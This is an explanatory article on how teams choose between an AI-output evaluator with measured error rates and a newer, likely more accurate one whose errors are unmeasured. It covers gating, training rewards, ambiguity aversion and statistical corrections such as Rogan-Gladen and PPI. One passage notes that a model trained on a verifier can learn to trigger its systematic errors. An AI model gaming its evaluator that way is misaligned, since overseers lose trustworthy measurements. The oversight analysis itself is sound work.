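# Choosing Between a Known-Flawed and an Unknown-Quality Evaluator in AI Oversight

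## Two kinds of evaluator and what is at stake in choosing

In artificial intelligence, an evaluator is anything that judges an AI system's output: a person who rates an answer, a program that compares the answer with a reference, or another AI model that reads it and returns a score. Developers rely on evaluators because a language model, a system that generates text or code in response to a written request (the prompt), produces far more output than they could check carefully. They use the evaluator's verdicts to decide which of two models is better, which answers reach users, and what training reinforces. Every evaluator makes mistakes, so a team may have to choose between one whose mistakes it has measured and another that is probably more accurate but whose mistakes nobody has measured.

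Human judgment has long been the reference standard. It is also slow and expensive, and people disagree with one another, according to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026). Fixed rules scale well where a task has a formal target, such as a number to match, but work poorly for essays or advice. Language models became another option because they can apply written criteria to open-ended text quickly. Some newer ones run code or look up sources before deciding, though You and colleagues found the gains uneven. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes code-based checks as cheap and reproducible but brittle, and models as flexible but in need of calibration against people. Human evaluators are called raters, language models used as evaluators are called judges, and evaluators that check answers to give a training reward are called verifiers.

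### Three uses of a verdict

The most common use of an evaluator is measurement. A team runs the evaluator over many outputs and uses the share it accepts to estimate how good the system is. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) sorted 49 studies of model judges by purpose, and 37 of them used the judges only for measurement.

An evaluator can also act as a gate that determines whether a particular output is released. In *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, a final check either releases a response or blocks it and substitutes a safe alternative. An evaluator's verdicts can also supply a training signal, most directly in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm adjusts the model toward outputs that earn reward. Only three of the 49 medical studies did this, though it is routine in mathematics and programming. In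 those fields, the same evaluator is often used for both measurement and training. Xin (2026) points out in *Where the Verifier Fails* that the same answer-checking programs produce both published mathematics benchmark scores and training rewards.

The best evaluator for one use may not be the best for another, because the effects of mistakes differ. In measurement, errors in opposite directions cancel, so an evaluator that wrongly accepts forty outputs and wrongly rejects forty others still gives the right total. When an evaluator is used as a gate, its errors don't cancel, and one kind usually does more harm than the other. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that screens prompts to coding agents for confidential data. The filter blocks a prompt even when its classifier times out, on the grounds that a missed leak is irreversible while a false alarm only inconveniences the programmer.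 In training, the model drifts toward whatever earns reward, so the evaluator's errors partly determine which outputs it has to judge later.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that a judge whose scores correlate with reference labels can still be poor at picking the best answer. The judge scored four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels, which many teams would accept. But using those scores to pick the best of the four captured only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over a random pick. Much of the correlation came from agreement about which prompts drew good answers. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27, and the judge's scores tied on about two thirds of the pairs. In a separate, easier test, the judge compared two answers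 directly and recovered 61.2% of the possible gain, against 21.1% when it scored the answers in the same pairs separately. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) makes the general point that choosing a judge requires separate evidence that it is useful for the particular target.

### The running example

Suppose a team has 1,000 outputs to judge, of which 700 are correct. Evaluator A accepts 80% of the correct outputs and 20% of the wrong ones. The team knows this because it has run A over several thousand similar items with an answer key, that is, with a verified correct verdict for each. Setting A's verdicts against the truth gives a two-by-two table:

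| | Output is correct | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 560 | 60 (false acceptances) |
| A rejects | 140 (false rejections) | 240 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the truth, which for A is 800 of 1,000, or 80%. The true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the evaluator accepts (560 of 700, or 80%), and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts (60 of 300, or 20%). Youden's index, written J, is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. It is 0.6 for A and 1 for a perfect evaluator. An evaluator that accepted every output would have an accuracy of 70% on these outputs but a J of 0.

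Evaluator B is newer. The team believes it to be 92% accurate, perhaps because of its results on other tasks, but nobody knows how its mistakes divide between false acceptances and false rejections. If the belief is right, B makes 80 mistakes per thousand where A makes 200. The two extreme ways of dividing them look like this:

| Per 1,000 outputs | A | B, all errors false acceptances | B, all errors false rejections |
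|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 560 | 700 | 620 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| Share accepted | 62% | 78% | 62% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 92% | 92% |
| J | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

Used for measurement, B might report anything from 62% to 78% when the true figure is 70%. Used as a gate, it might let through anywhere from 0 to 80 wrong outputs, compared with A's 60. If the 92% figure is right, B scores higher than A on J however its mistakes divide between accepting wrong outputs and rejecting correct ones. The case for A therefore has to rest on something J leaves out, or on doubt about the 92%.

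An evaluator's accuracy also depends on how many of the outputs it judges are correct. Suppose the next system gets only 30% of its answers right, and both evaluators keep their true- and false-positive rates. A's accuracy stays at 80%, while B's drops to 81% if all its mistakes are false acceptances and rises to 97% if all are false rejections.

### Degrees of knowledge

True- and false-positive rates don't show which outputs an evaluator gets wrong. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random when its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. A systematic error depends on some recognizable property, such as the format of the answer. Random error rates stay constant during training, but a model can learn to produce or avoid the outputs that trigger a systematic error, which changes the rates.

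Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, express the role of J in a single equation. Score an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0, and do the same for the truth. Then

average verdict = false-positive rate + J × truth.

A's verdicts average 0.2 on wrong outputs and 0.8 on correct ones, and J is the difference between these averages. These figures hold for every kind of output if the errors are random, but only as averages over the mix of outputs used to measure the rates if the errors are systematic. An evaluator with systematic errors may therefore have a high J overall but a zero or negative J on some kind of output within that mix.

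A team can know an evaluator's errors in more or less detail. The least detailed knowledge is an overall error rate, and for B the team has only a belief about that rate. It is more useful to know how often the evaluator wrongly accepts and how often it wrongly rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting and model judges mostly by accepting, with exceptions on both sides. It is more useful still to know how the errors depend on features of the item. For example, one program in Xin's audit accepted 16% of wrong answers that missed the reference number by one, but the rate was 0% for numbers below a threshold and 100% for numbers above it.

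Finally, anyone choosing an evaluator needs to know which errors it shares with others, because a second evaluator helps only if it is right where the first is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with classifier-like alternatives. On graded criteria, the two kinds agreed more with each other than with the human labels, and passing doubtful cases from one to the other gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

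An evaluator's full error pattern is how often it errs, in which direction, and on which kinds of item. An evaluator is characterized if somebody has measured this pattern on items like those it will judge, and opaque if the pattern is unknown, whatever its average accuracy. These are two ends of a scale. The two rates quoted for A give its overall error rate and the split by direction, but to learn which kinds of item it gets wrong, the team would have to sort its several thousand items by topic or format.

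### Known, small and readable

An evaluator's error pattern can be known and still be bad, as A's is. Knowing the error pattern is also different from being able to explain how the evaluator works. People tend to confuse the two because a short program that anyone can read feels like a known quantity, even when its error pattern is unknown.

Xin's audit shows that people can misjudge where an evaluator's errors lie even when its code is open to inspection. The audit covered four configurations of widely used answer checkers, all with open code. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve their mathematical meaning, so any rejection was certainly a mistake. The four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the cases. Earlier accounts had attributed such failures to the difficulty of parsing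 mathematical notation, but in one configuration 93.0% of the failures that counted as defects came from whitespace and punctuation.

Unit tests, small programs that check whether other code behaves as it should, have the same trouble. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, had four maintainers of open-source projects review AI-written patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after adjusting for noise in their decisions. Some of that gap reflects a stricter standard, since maintainers also reject code for clumsy style. OpenAI has noted that tests taken from real projects can also err the other way by being too strict, because their writers meant to validate one specific change. The maintainers were imperfect evaluators too, accepting only 68% of a set of human-written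 patches that the projects had already merged.

Conversely, a black box can be well measured. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model, a neural network trained to score answers, that accepts 2.0% of wrong responses and rejects 39.2% of correct ones. Its J is about 0.59, almost exactly A's, and people can use those numbers without understanding how the model works internally. However, the wrong responses in that test were synthetic corruptions, so the model counts as characterized only to the extent that real mistakes resemble them. *Dear Algo* (2026), on a system for search and recommendation, also ties validation to the whole instrument, meaning the model version together with its prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings and threshold. A characterized judge may therefore become opaque again if its prompt changes.

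### Where the choice arises

In practice, the choice between A and B is most often between an answer-matching rule whose rejections a team has audited and a model judge that handles more kinds of answer but whose pattern of mistakes is unknown. It can also be between a long-serving pool of human raters and a new model. Business Standard relayed reports that the contractor employing raters of Google's AI answers was training an automatic system that could take over their work.

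Content moderation at Meta is a similar case, except that the evaluators judge users' posts. In June 2026, MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) cited a report that the company would send more of its human review requests to language models by the end of the year. By November, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), Meta was citing tests in which its AI systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 percent more violations, while staff complained that the systems often removed posts they should have left alone and struggled with nuance, particularly outside English. Both accounts can be true, because Meta's error figure is an average, while the complaint is about the direction of the errors and which posts they affect. The human reviewers, however long they have done the job, are also a characterized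 evaluator only if someone has checked their verdicts against an answer key.

### The two arguments

The argument for choosing A, despite its lower accuracy, has four premises.

1. Known errors are correctable. A team that watches A accept 62% of outputs, and knows both of A's rates, can work back to the true 70%.
2. Errors are discoverable at a bearable cost. Somebody can assemble enough items with an answer key, and the pattern is regular enough to show up in them.
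3. Errors are stable. The rates that the team measured still hold on the outputs A goes on to judge, including those of a model trained on A's verdicts.
4. Unknown errors do more harm. B's 80 mistakes may all lie in the expensive direction or cluster where nobody looks, and since nobody will correct for them they can cost more than A's 200.

Correctability is useful only with discoverability and stability, because the team needs to know A's error rates to correct for them, and those rates must still be true when it does. Together, these three premises establish only that the team can improve on A's raw verdicts. Preferring A to B, which starts with fewer than half as many mistakes, also requires the premise about harm. How much each premise matters depends on how the team uses the evaluator. At a gate, for instance, the team may know that 60 of A's 620 accepted outputs are wrong without knowing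 which 60.

The rival argument is that the team should choose by expected accuracy. Someone who believes that B is 92% accurate already expects 80 mistakes per thousand, and not knowing how they divide is no reason in itself to expect more. If the division matters, the team can measure it. Xin's audit needed no human labels and ran on five ordinary processor nodes. The team could also test B on the items it used to measure A. It would then be choosing between two evaluators whose errors it has measured, one of which is probably better.

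Characterizing B is easy where an answer key exists. But B may be attractive precisely for work that is too hard for anyone to check, where characterizing it could be very difficult. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues on formal grounds that certifying the limits of what an evaluator can tell apart requires a sharper evaluator, which has limits of its own. This difficulty affects both arguments, because characterizing A on such work requires the same answer key.

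## When uncertainty about accuracy should change the choice

### A single verdict

The argument for choosing by expected accuracy is strongest when only one verdict is at stake. Suppose B is either 98% or 86% accurate, the team thinks the two equally likely, and in both cases B has the same error rate on correct and wrong answers. The system being judged gets 70% of its answers right, and B accepts one of its answers. The chance that an answer is correct and B accepts it is either 70% of 98% or 70% of 86%, which averages 64.4%. The chance that an answer is wrong and B accepts it averages 2.4%. An accepted answer is therefore correct with a probability of 64.4/66.8, or 96%, compared with 90% for A. A team that knew B was exactly 92% accurate would also get 96%.

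The Bayesian benchmark in economics is to treat a source whose accuracy may be high or low as a source of medium accuracy, as Yucheng Liang (2025) explains in *Learning from Unknown Information Sources*. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version: a person who sees a verdict without knowing which kind of source it came from is in the same position as a person consulting the average source. One of its examples, translated into verdicts, mixes in equal parts a source that always accepts, one that always rejects and one that is always right. Anyone who cannot tell them apart has, in effect, a source that is right two times in three.

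B's advantage here doesn't depend on the stakes. If the team reversed one in seven of B's verdicts at random, B would accept 80% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, exactly as A does. Those altered verdicts would be as useful to the team as A's, so B's original verdicts must be at least as useful.

By this benchmark, B can also remain the better choice when the team has considerable doubts about it. Suppose the team thinks there is a one-in-four chance that B is pure noise, and so right half the time, and otherwise trusts the 92% figure. B's average accuracy is then 81.5%, still slightly above A's. *Learning about Informativeness* (Huang, 2026) studies people who cannot tell whether their source is informative or pure noise. If the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand, they lose nothing by acting as if the source were informative, because under pure noise either answer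 is as good as the other. If one answer is more likely beforehand, following the source can mean giving up that default, and a very surprising signal may be stronger evidence that the source is noise than that the default is wrong. In the running example, the default is to accept, which is right 70% of the time, so B's rejection should overturn it only if B's average accuracy is above 70%.

### Guarding against the worst case

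The previous calculation assumed that B's mistakes divide evenly between correct and wrong outputs. If the team doesn't know how they divide, its choice can depend on the decision rule it uses. Consider a gate where only false acceptances count, and A falsely accepts 6% of all the outputs it judges. If B is 92% accurate, its figure is between 0% and 8%. A team that considers every division of B's mistakes equally likely expects 4% and chooses B, while a team that wants the best worst case compares 6% with 8% and chooses A. Over 10,000 outputs, the second team accepts 600 wrong ones, rather than the 400 expected with B, to rule out the possibility of accepting 800.

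That comparison leaves out false rejections, and A makes many of them. If a false rejection counts as 1 unit of harm and a false acceptance as k units, A's errors add up to 60k + 140 units per thousand outputs. B's add up to 80k in the worst case, provided k is at least 1. A therefore has the better worst case only if k is greater than 7. k may well be that high for a filter that blocks leaks of confidential data, but probably isn't for a program that grades practice exercises. Doubt about the 92% figure lowers this threshold considerably. If the team allows that B may be only 86% accurate, B's worst case rises to 140k, and A has the better worst case once k exceeds 1.75.

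Cautious rules can also lead to different choices. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. If we count only false acceptances and take the 92% as given, a team that picks A could fall short by 6 points, because B might have made none. A team that picks B could fall short by at most 2 points, so this rule favors B.

Even in the worst case, B is only slightly less informative than A. If all its mistakes are false acceptances, B accepts 700 correct outputs and 80 wrong ones per thousand. Randomly rejecting a fifth of those accepted outputs would leave 560 correct and 64 wrong, compared with A's 560 and 60. So the worst-case argument for A is weak if the team trusts the 92% figure, and depends mostly on the possibility that the figure is wrong.

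### Doubt that many verdicts share

Over 10,000 verdicts, A makes about 2,000 errors, with a standard deviation of 40 if the errors are independent. An evaluator known to be 92% accurate would make 800 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 27. If B is equally likely to be 98% or 86% accurate, it makes either about 200 errors or about 1,400. The average is still 800, but the standard deviation is about 600.

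Using B for more verdicts doesn't reduce this spread relative to the total. Chance variation in A's error rate shrinks from about 1.3 percentage points over 1,000 verdicts to 0.4 over 10,000, but B's error rate stays uncertain by 6 points because the same uncertainty applies to every verdict. A's error rate also has some uncertainty that more verdicts don't remove. If the team measured it on 4,000 items, the true rate could easily be 0.6 points higher or lower than measured, or about 63 errors in 10,000 verdicts.

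None of this is a reason to choose A, since 1,400 errors are still fewer than 2,000. For shared doubt to favor A, B must have some chance of being worse than A, and harm must rise faster than the number of errors. Suppose B has a 0.8 probability of being 97% accurate and a 0.2 probability of being 72% accurate. Its expected accuracy is still 92%, but it now makes either 300 errors or 2,800. If every error does the same harm, B is still the better choice. But if the project can tolerate up to 2,200 errors and fails with any more, it will almost never fail with A and will fail one time in five with B. A team that only needs a total has another reason to prefer A, because it can correct A's count for the known errors, as the next section explains.

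The situation is different if the doubt is fresh for each verdict, as when many evaluators of varying quality give one verdict each on the same question. Immorlica and colleagues compare a learner who knows which source gave each verdict with one who sees only the verdicts. Both know the overall mix of sources. The informed learner does better the more the sources differ, because she can lean on the good ones and discount the bad. The uninformed learner gains nothing from variety, since only the average source matters to her. But she can make up the difference with more data. For yes-or-no questions, and in large samples, she needs at most

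2 log(1 − J) / log(1 − J²)

times as many verdicts, where J is Youden's index for the average source. If that is 0.6, like A's, the multiple is about 4.1. If it is 0.02, barely better than guessing, the multiple is about 101.

This result assumes that no source is worse than chance. If some sources are reliably wrong, the informed learner can reverse their verdicts, but for the uninformed learner they may cancel out the good ones entirely, and then no amount of data is enough. The result also does not help a team that takes all its verdicts from B. In the model, a bad draw affects only one verdict because each comes from a newly drawn source, whereas if B is a bad draw, it affects all the team's verdicts.

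### Well informed or well understood

Sethi and Yildiz (2016), in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, distinguish two reasons an opinion can be hard to use: the person giving it may have little evidence, and the listener may not know what that person would have thought without any evidence. In their examples, a promotion committee may learn more from a senior generalist whose reviews it has read for years than from a young specialist whose judgments are strong but unfamiliar. An election forecaster may learn more from a pollster whose lean is well known than from one with a bigger sample and an unknown lean.

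In the model there is an unknown quantity θ, such as the merit of a candidate. A source observes a signal x, which equals θ plus random noise. The precision of the signal is π, meaning that the noise has variance 1/π. The source also has a perspective μ, which is its estimate of θ before seeing the signal. Its opinion is a weighted average of the two:

opinion = μ/(1 + π) + πx/(1 + π).

The better its evidence, the less weight the source puts on its perspective. The listener knows π but is unsure of μ, and v is the precision of her knowledge of it. To get at the evidence, she multiplies the opinion by (1 + π)/π, which gives

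θ + noise in the signal + μ/π.

The noise in the signal has variance 1/π. Her uncertainty about μ has variance 1/v, and because μ is divided by π it contributes 1/(π²v). The two are independent, so the total variance of the noise is

1/π + 1/(π²v).

The listener does best to consult the source for which this total is lowest. A few values show how the trade works:

| Source | π | v | Noise from thin evidence | Noise from unknown perspective | Total |
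|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better informed, poorly understood | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Less informed, well understood | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Very well informed, poorly understood | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

The less informed source beats the better informed one in the first row, although its evidence is only half as precise. A sensible person would prefer the weaker source here, even without any special fear of the worst case. But the source in the last row easily beats both of the others, even though it is no better understood than the one in the first. The second term falls with the square of π, so a source with very good evidence doesn't need to be well understood.

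The formula does not include the average value of μ. If the listener knows that a reviewer marks two grades too low, she can add two grades and have the same information an unbiased reviewer would have given her. She loses information only when she is unsure of the size of the bias, so a small uncertain bias is worse for her than a large known one. Sethi and Yildiz conclude that the choice of source depends on how well the listener understands its perspective, not on how far that perspective is from her own.

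This is the best theoretical support for preferring a characterized evaluator, but it applies to a particular kind of evaluator. In the model, an opinion is a number on a continuous scale, and bias shifts it by an amount the listener can undo. An accept-or-reject verdict can't be corrected this way, because A's error rates don't show which of its verdicts are wrong. The model also assumes that the source's precision is publicly known, so it describes a case where the team knows how precise B's evidence is but not how biased B is. If the team has only a belief about B's accuracy, it is uncertain about π as well.

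### How a familiar source shuts out better ones

A listener learns something about a source's perspective from each opinion she hears. In the model, v rises for the source she consults and does not change for the others. A source she happened to consult early becomes easier to interpret, so she consults it again, which makes it even easier to interpret.

Sethi and Yildiz work out when this becomes permanent. If the precision of every source's evidence varies between 1 and 2 from one occasion to the next, and the listener starts with the same v for every source, the outcome depends on that starting v. Above 0.5, she never rules out any source, and in the long run she consults whoever is best informed on each occasion. Below 0.5, she may permanently limit herself to a small group. Below about 0.07, she stays with her first source forever.

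In an example of the last kind of case, v starts at 0.05 and a single consultation adds at least 0.25, so the familiar source now has a v of at least 0.30. At the lowest precision, 1, the noise in its opinion has a variance of at most 1 + 1/0.30, or about 4.3. At the highest precision, 2, the noise in an unfamiliar source's opinion has a variance of 0.5 + 1/(4 × 0.05), or 5.5. The listener therefore prefers the familiar source whatever the precision of each. Because she never consults the unfamiliar one, her preference never changes.

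Each of her choices is correct, given what she knows and that she cares only about the present question. The loss comes later, when she keeps passing over better-informed people. Other models produce similar results through different mechanisms. Huang cites Min (2026), in which slight uncertainty about how signals arise can lead a person to rely solely on a familiar source that is less informative than the alternative. In the "learning traps" described in *Complementary Information and Learning Traps* (Liang and Mu, 2018), a whole community gets stuck on inferior sources because of how pieces of information complement one another.

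In Sethi and Yildiz's model, a listener with good evidence of her own learns more about a source's perspective, because she can better guess what the source saw. She learns less about that perspective when the source has good evidence. *Learning to Interpret Forecasts* (Lukyanov and Ogorodnikov, 2026) builds on this with a model of a company that sells two forecasts in succession. In its numerical example, where perfect foresight is worth 1, a first forecast is worth 0.083 to a customer if it is based on more evidence and 0.023 if it is based on less. But the forecast based on less evidence reveals more about the company's method, which raises the value of the second forecast from 0.273 to 0.371. A company that cares enough about the second sale may deliberately sell the worse forecast first.

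The effect requires that extra evidence reduce the weight of the method's fixed slant, as it does in Sethi and Yildiz's formula. It may not hold if evidence only makes the forecast less noisy. An independent test of the method removes the dilemma, because customers then know the slant and can subtract it from both forecasts. Lukyanov and Ogorodnikov find that the company may refuse to pay for the test even when the test would benefit customers by more than it costs, because the company can't collect all of that benefit through higher prices.

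A team can also be wrong about the evaluator it knows better. *Learning Source Biases* (Lin Hu and two co-authors, 2023) analyzes people who hold wrong beliefs about sources they think they know, and finds that those errors distort what they learn about new sources. If a team misjudges A and then uses A to assess B, its errors about A would likewise distort what it learns about B.

### What people do with sources of unknown accuracy

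People tend to give uncertain sources less weight than Bayesian updating implies. In a laboratory experiment, Liang gave subjects information from sources whose accuracy might be high or low and compared their reactions with the reaction that a source of medium accuracy would warrant. The subjects underreacted, more to good news than to bad. Liang found the same pattern in stock price reactions to analysts' earnings forecasts, treating analysts with no forecasting record as the uncertain sources. The market evidence is harder to interpret, since these analysts may differ from established ones in other ways that investors can see, but it suggests that the behavior isn't confined to low-stakes experiments with students.

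Markets may dampen the uneven reaction to good and bad news when the quality of information is unclear. *Information Ambiguity, Market Institutions and Asset Prices* (2025) reports an experiment with three trading systems, in which such information made prices react too strongly to bad news and too weakly to good. The asymmetry was greatest in individual prediction markets and smallest in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both post offers, because the two sides' biases ran in opposite directions and largely canceled out.

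An experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) gives reason to doubt that people will use a source properly once they are told how accurate it is. (DGP stands for data-generating process, the mechanism that produces a message.) In the experiment, 377 people each saw 160 photographs and estimated how likely it was that the person pictured was over 21. An AI assistant then labelled each photograph "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answers. About half of them knew nothing about the assistant. The others were told that it was right about 76% of the time overall, about 83% when the person was over 21 and 70% when the person was under 21.

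The two groups revised their answers in much the same way. Before the advice, participants leaned to the correct side 61.8% of the time, and afterwards 66.2%, while the assistant alone managed 76.3%. Their mistakes were not all in one direction either. When participants were fairly unsure and the assistant pointed the other way, they moved by about 8 percentage points. Someone who started at 45% and applied the stated rates by Bayes' rule would move by about 24. When participants had been nearly certain that a person was under 21 and the assistant disagreed, their average answer jumped from 2.5% to 31.8%, where Bayes' rule gives about 7%. (Both of these Bayesian figures assume that the assistant's errors are independent of the participant's, which is doubtful when both are looking at the same photograph.)

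The experiment doesn't contradict Liang's, because the two groups ended up with similar beliefs about the assistant's overall accuracy (68% and 67%). People without information had guessed fairly well. But the experiment does show that users who see an evaluator's error rates may not act on them, and the case for A depends on somebody acting on them.

### Is aversion to unknown odds a mistake?

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the same colors. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever color wins, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. No single estimate of the second urn's mix can justify this, because red and black would each have to make up less than half of the balls.

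Those who consider it a mistake note that the bettor can toss a coin to decide which color to bet on, which makes the odds on the second urn even whatever is in it. This works because the bettor gets to choose the color. A team choosing an evaluator for a gate can't choose whether false acceptances or false rejections will be more harmful, so it can't use a coin toss to remove its exposure to B's unknown pattern of errors.

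Caution is also easier to defend when the evaluator's seller chose the tests behind the 92% figure. An even prior over B's possible error patterns is then too generous, and the team should expect worse. But this concern is still about expected accuracy, so a team that shares it can lower its estimate below 92% and compare again.

Aversion to unknown odds may not explain the behavior Liang observed. In an earlier version of the work, a thesis also titled *Learning from unknown information sources*, Liang (2020) found no correlation between how subjects reacted to information of uncertain accuracy and how much they valued bets with uncertain odds.

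A bettor who declines the second urn gives up one bet, but a team that adopts aversion as a standing policy, and doesn't test B separately, never finds out whether B was the better evaluator. Each further use of A also widens the gap in familiarity. In Sethi and Yildiz's model, when listeners care about future questions as well as the present one, some accept a worse answer today to get to know an unfamiliar source.

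## Measuring a system with an evaluator whose error rates are known

Known errors are easiest to correct for when a team wants only a rate, such as the share of a system's answers that are right. The team can adjust for how often A makes each kind of mistake without finding the individual mistakes. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

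### Working back to the true rate

The correction starts from the equation in Gupta and Joshi's survey. If t is the true share of correct outputs, then

acceptance rate = false-positive rate + J × t.

Solving for t gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

t = (acceptance rate − false-positive rate) / J.

A accepts 62% of the outputs in the running example, and (0.62 − 0.20)/0.6 is 0.70, the true rate.

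A's raw figure is 8 points too low here, but the size and direction of the error depend on the system. A would report 38% for a system that is right 30% of the time, 50% for one that is right half the time, and 74% for one that is right 90% of the time. It flatters weak systems, marks down strong ones, and shrinks every difference between two systems to six tenths of its true size. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, locate the crossover in general: the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below

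false-positive rate / (false-positive rate + false-rejection rate)

and too low when it is above. For a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, the crossover is at 75%.

The team can't correct B in this way because it knows neither of B's error rates. B's raw figure lies between 62% and 78%, and running B on more outputs makes that figure more precise without removing its bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that high agreement with the truth never rules out such bias. If an evaluator is right a share r of the time, its raw figure can be too high or too low by up to 1 − r. If the bias can differ between systems, the raw figures reliably rank only systems whose true rates differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 16 points for B. Leading models often differ by a few points at most, so ranking them this way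 would require an evaluator that is right more than 99% of the time.

The ranking can even be completely reversed. Suppose a model's answers serve as the key for a set of yes-or-no questions, and every model under test correctly answers all the questions that the key gets right, plus some that it gets wrong. Each of those extra correct answers disagrees with the key and is marked wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score.

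### How many outputs A needs

A's corrected rate is unbiased but noisier than the raw one. Over n outputs, A's acceptance rate has a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38/n), or 0.49/√n, and dividing by J raises this to 0.81/√n. The corrected rate's standard error is therefore 8 percentage points at 100 outputs, 2.6 at 1,000 and 0.8 at 10,000.

B's worst-case bias is 8 points at every sample size. If we also count B's sampling noise and compare root-mean-square errors, A's error falls below B's worst case at 65 to 75 outputs, depending on which way B errs. A team that considers every division of B's mistakes equally likely should prefer A from about 210 outputs onward, and most evaluations are larger than that.

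B's raw rate is unbiased if its errors happen to balance, with 40 false acceptances and 40 false rejections per thousand outputs. It then has a standard error of 0.46/√n and beats A's corrected rate at any sample size. B is still the better choice if its errors split no more unevenly than about 50 to 30 at 1,000 outputs, or about 43 to 37 at 10,000. But this balance wouldn't carry over to another system. With the same error rates, B would overrate a system that is right 30% of the time by almost 8 percentage points.

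### What it costs to know the rates

These figures assume that the team knows A's rates exactly. In reality it estimated them from a labelled sample, meaning outputs with an answer key, and the sampling error in those estimates passes into the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give the combined variance as

[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − t)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² s(1 − s)/m₁] / J².

Here a is the acceptance rate over n outputs, f is the false-positive rate measured on m₀ wrong outputs, and s is the true-positive rate measured on m₁ correct ones. Only the first term shrinks as A judges more outputs. If the labelled sample has 4,000 items, 70% of them correct, the other two terms contribute a standard error of 1.1 points, so the total at 10,000 outputs is 1.3 points instead of the 0.8 from the first term alone. With 200 labelled items, those two terms contribute 4.7 points no matter how many outputs A judges.

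That can be worse than having no evaluator. If the 200 labelled items are outputs of the system under test, the team can count the correct ones and get a standard error of 3.2 points. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge improves on the labels alone. A judge that is equally good at recognizing correct and wrong answers needs a J above about 0.71, which means being right about 85% of the time, and even that is enough only if the system is right half the time. Evaluator A falls short, as did all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, although stronger judges came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the small model GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

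Correction produces reliable error bars. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with the same J as A (0.6) that assessed 1,000 outputs after calibration on 200 labelled ones, and they repeated the simulation 10,000 times for each of 21 true rates. The 95% intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's errors canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time at every value. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, the corrected intervals were also reliable, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

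### Correcting an evaluator without knowing its rates

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), introduced by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023, doesn't require separate rates for the evaluator's false acceptances and false rejections. The team runs the evaluator on all the outputs and labels a random subset as correct or incorrect. In that subset, it subtracts the share of outputs that are correct from the share the evaluator accepts. It then subtracts this difference from the acceptance rate on all the outputs. Suppose B accepts 76% of 10,000 outputs, and in the labelled subset it accepts 77% when only 71% are correct. The difference is 6 points, so the team estimates that 70% of all the outputs are correct.

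A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the evaluator's contribution by a weight chosen to minimize the variance. If the verdicts carry little information, the weight approaches zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the labels. The Rogan-Gladen correction has no such weight, and its variance grows as 1/J², so halving J quadruples it, other things equal. The table compares the two methods for a system that is right 70% of the time, assuming 200 labelled outputs from that system, unlimited further verdicts, and an evaluator equally accurate on correct and wrong outputs. The entries are standard errors in percentage points.

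| Evaluator is right | J | Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ | Labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 80% (A) | 0.6 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 8.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 17.3 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even basic PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples for every informative but imperfect evaluator. In their simulations with 2,000 outputs, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals when the evaluator was right 60% of the time.

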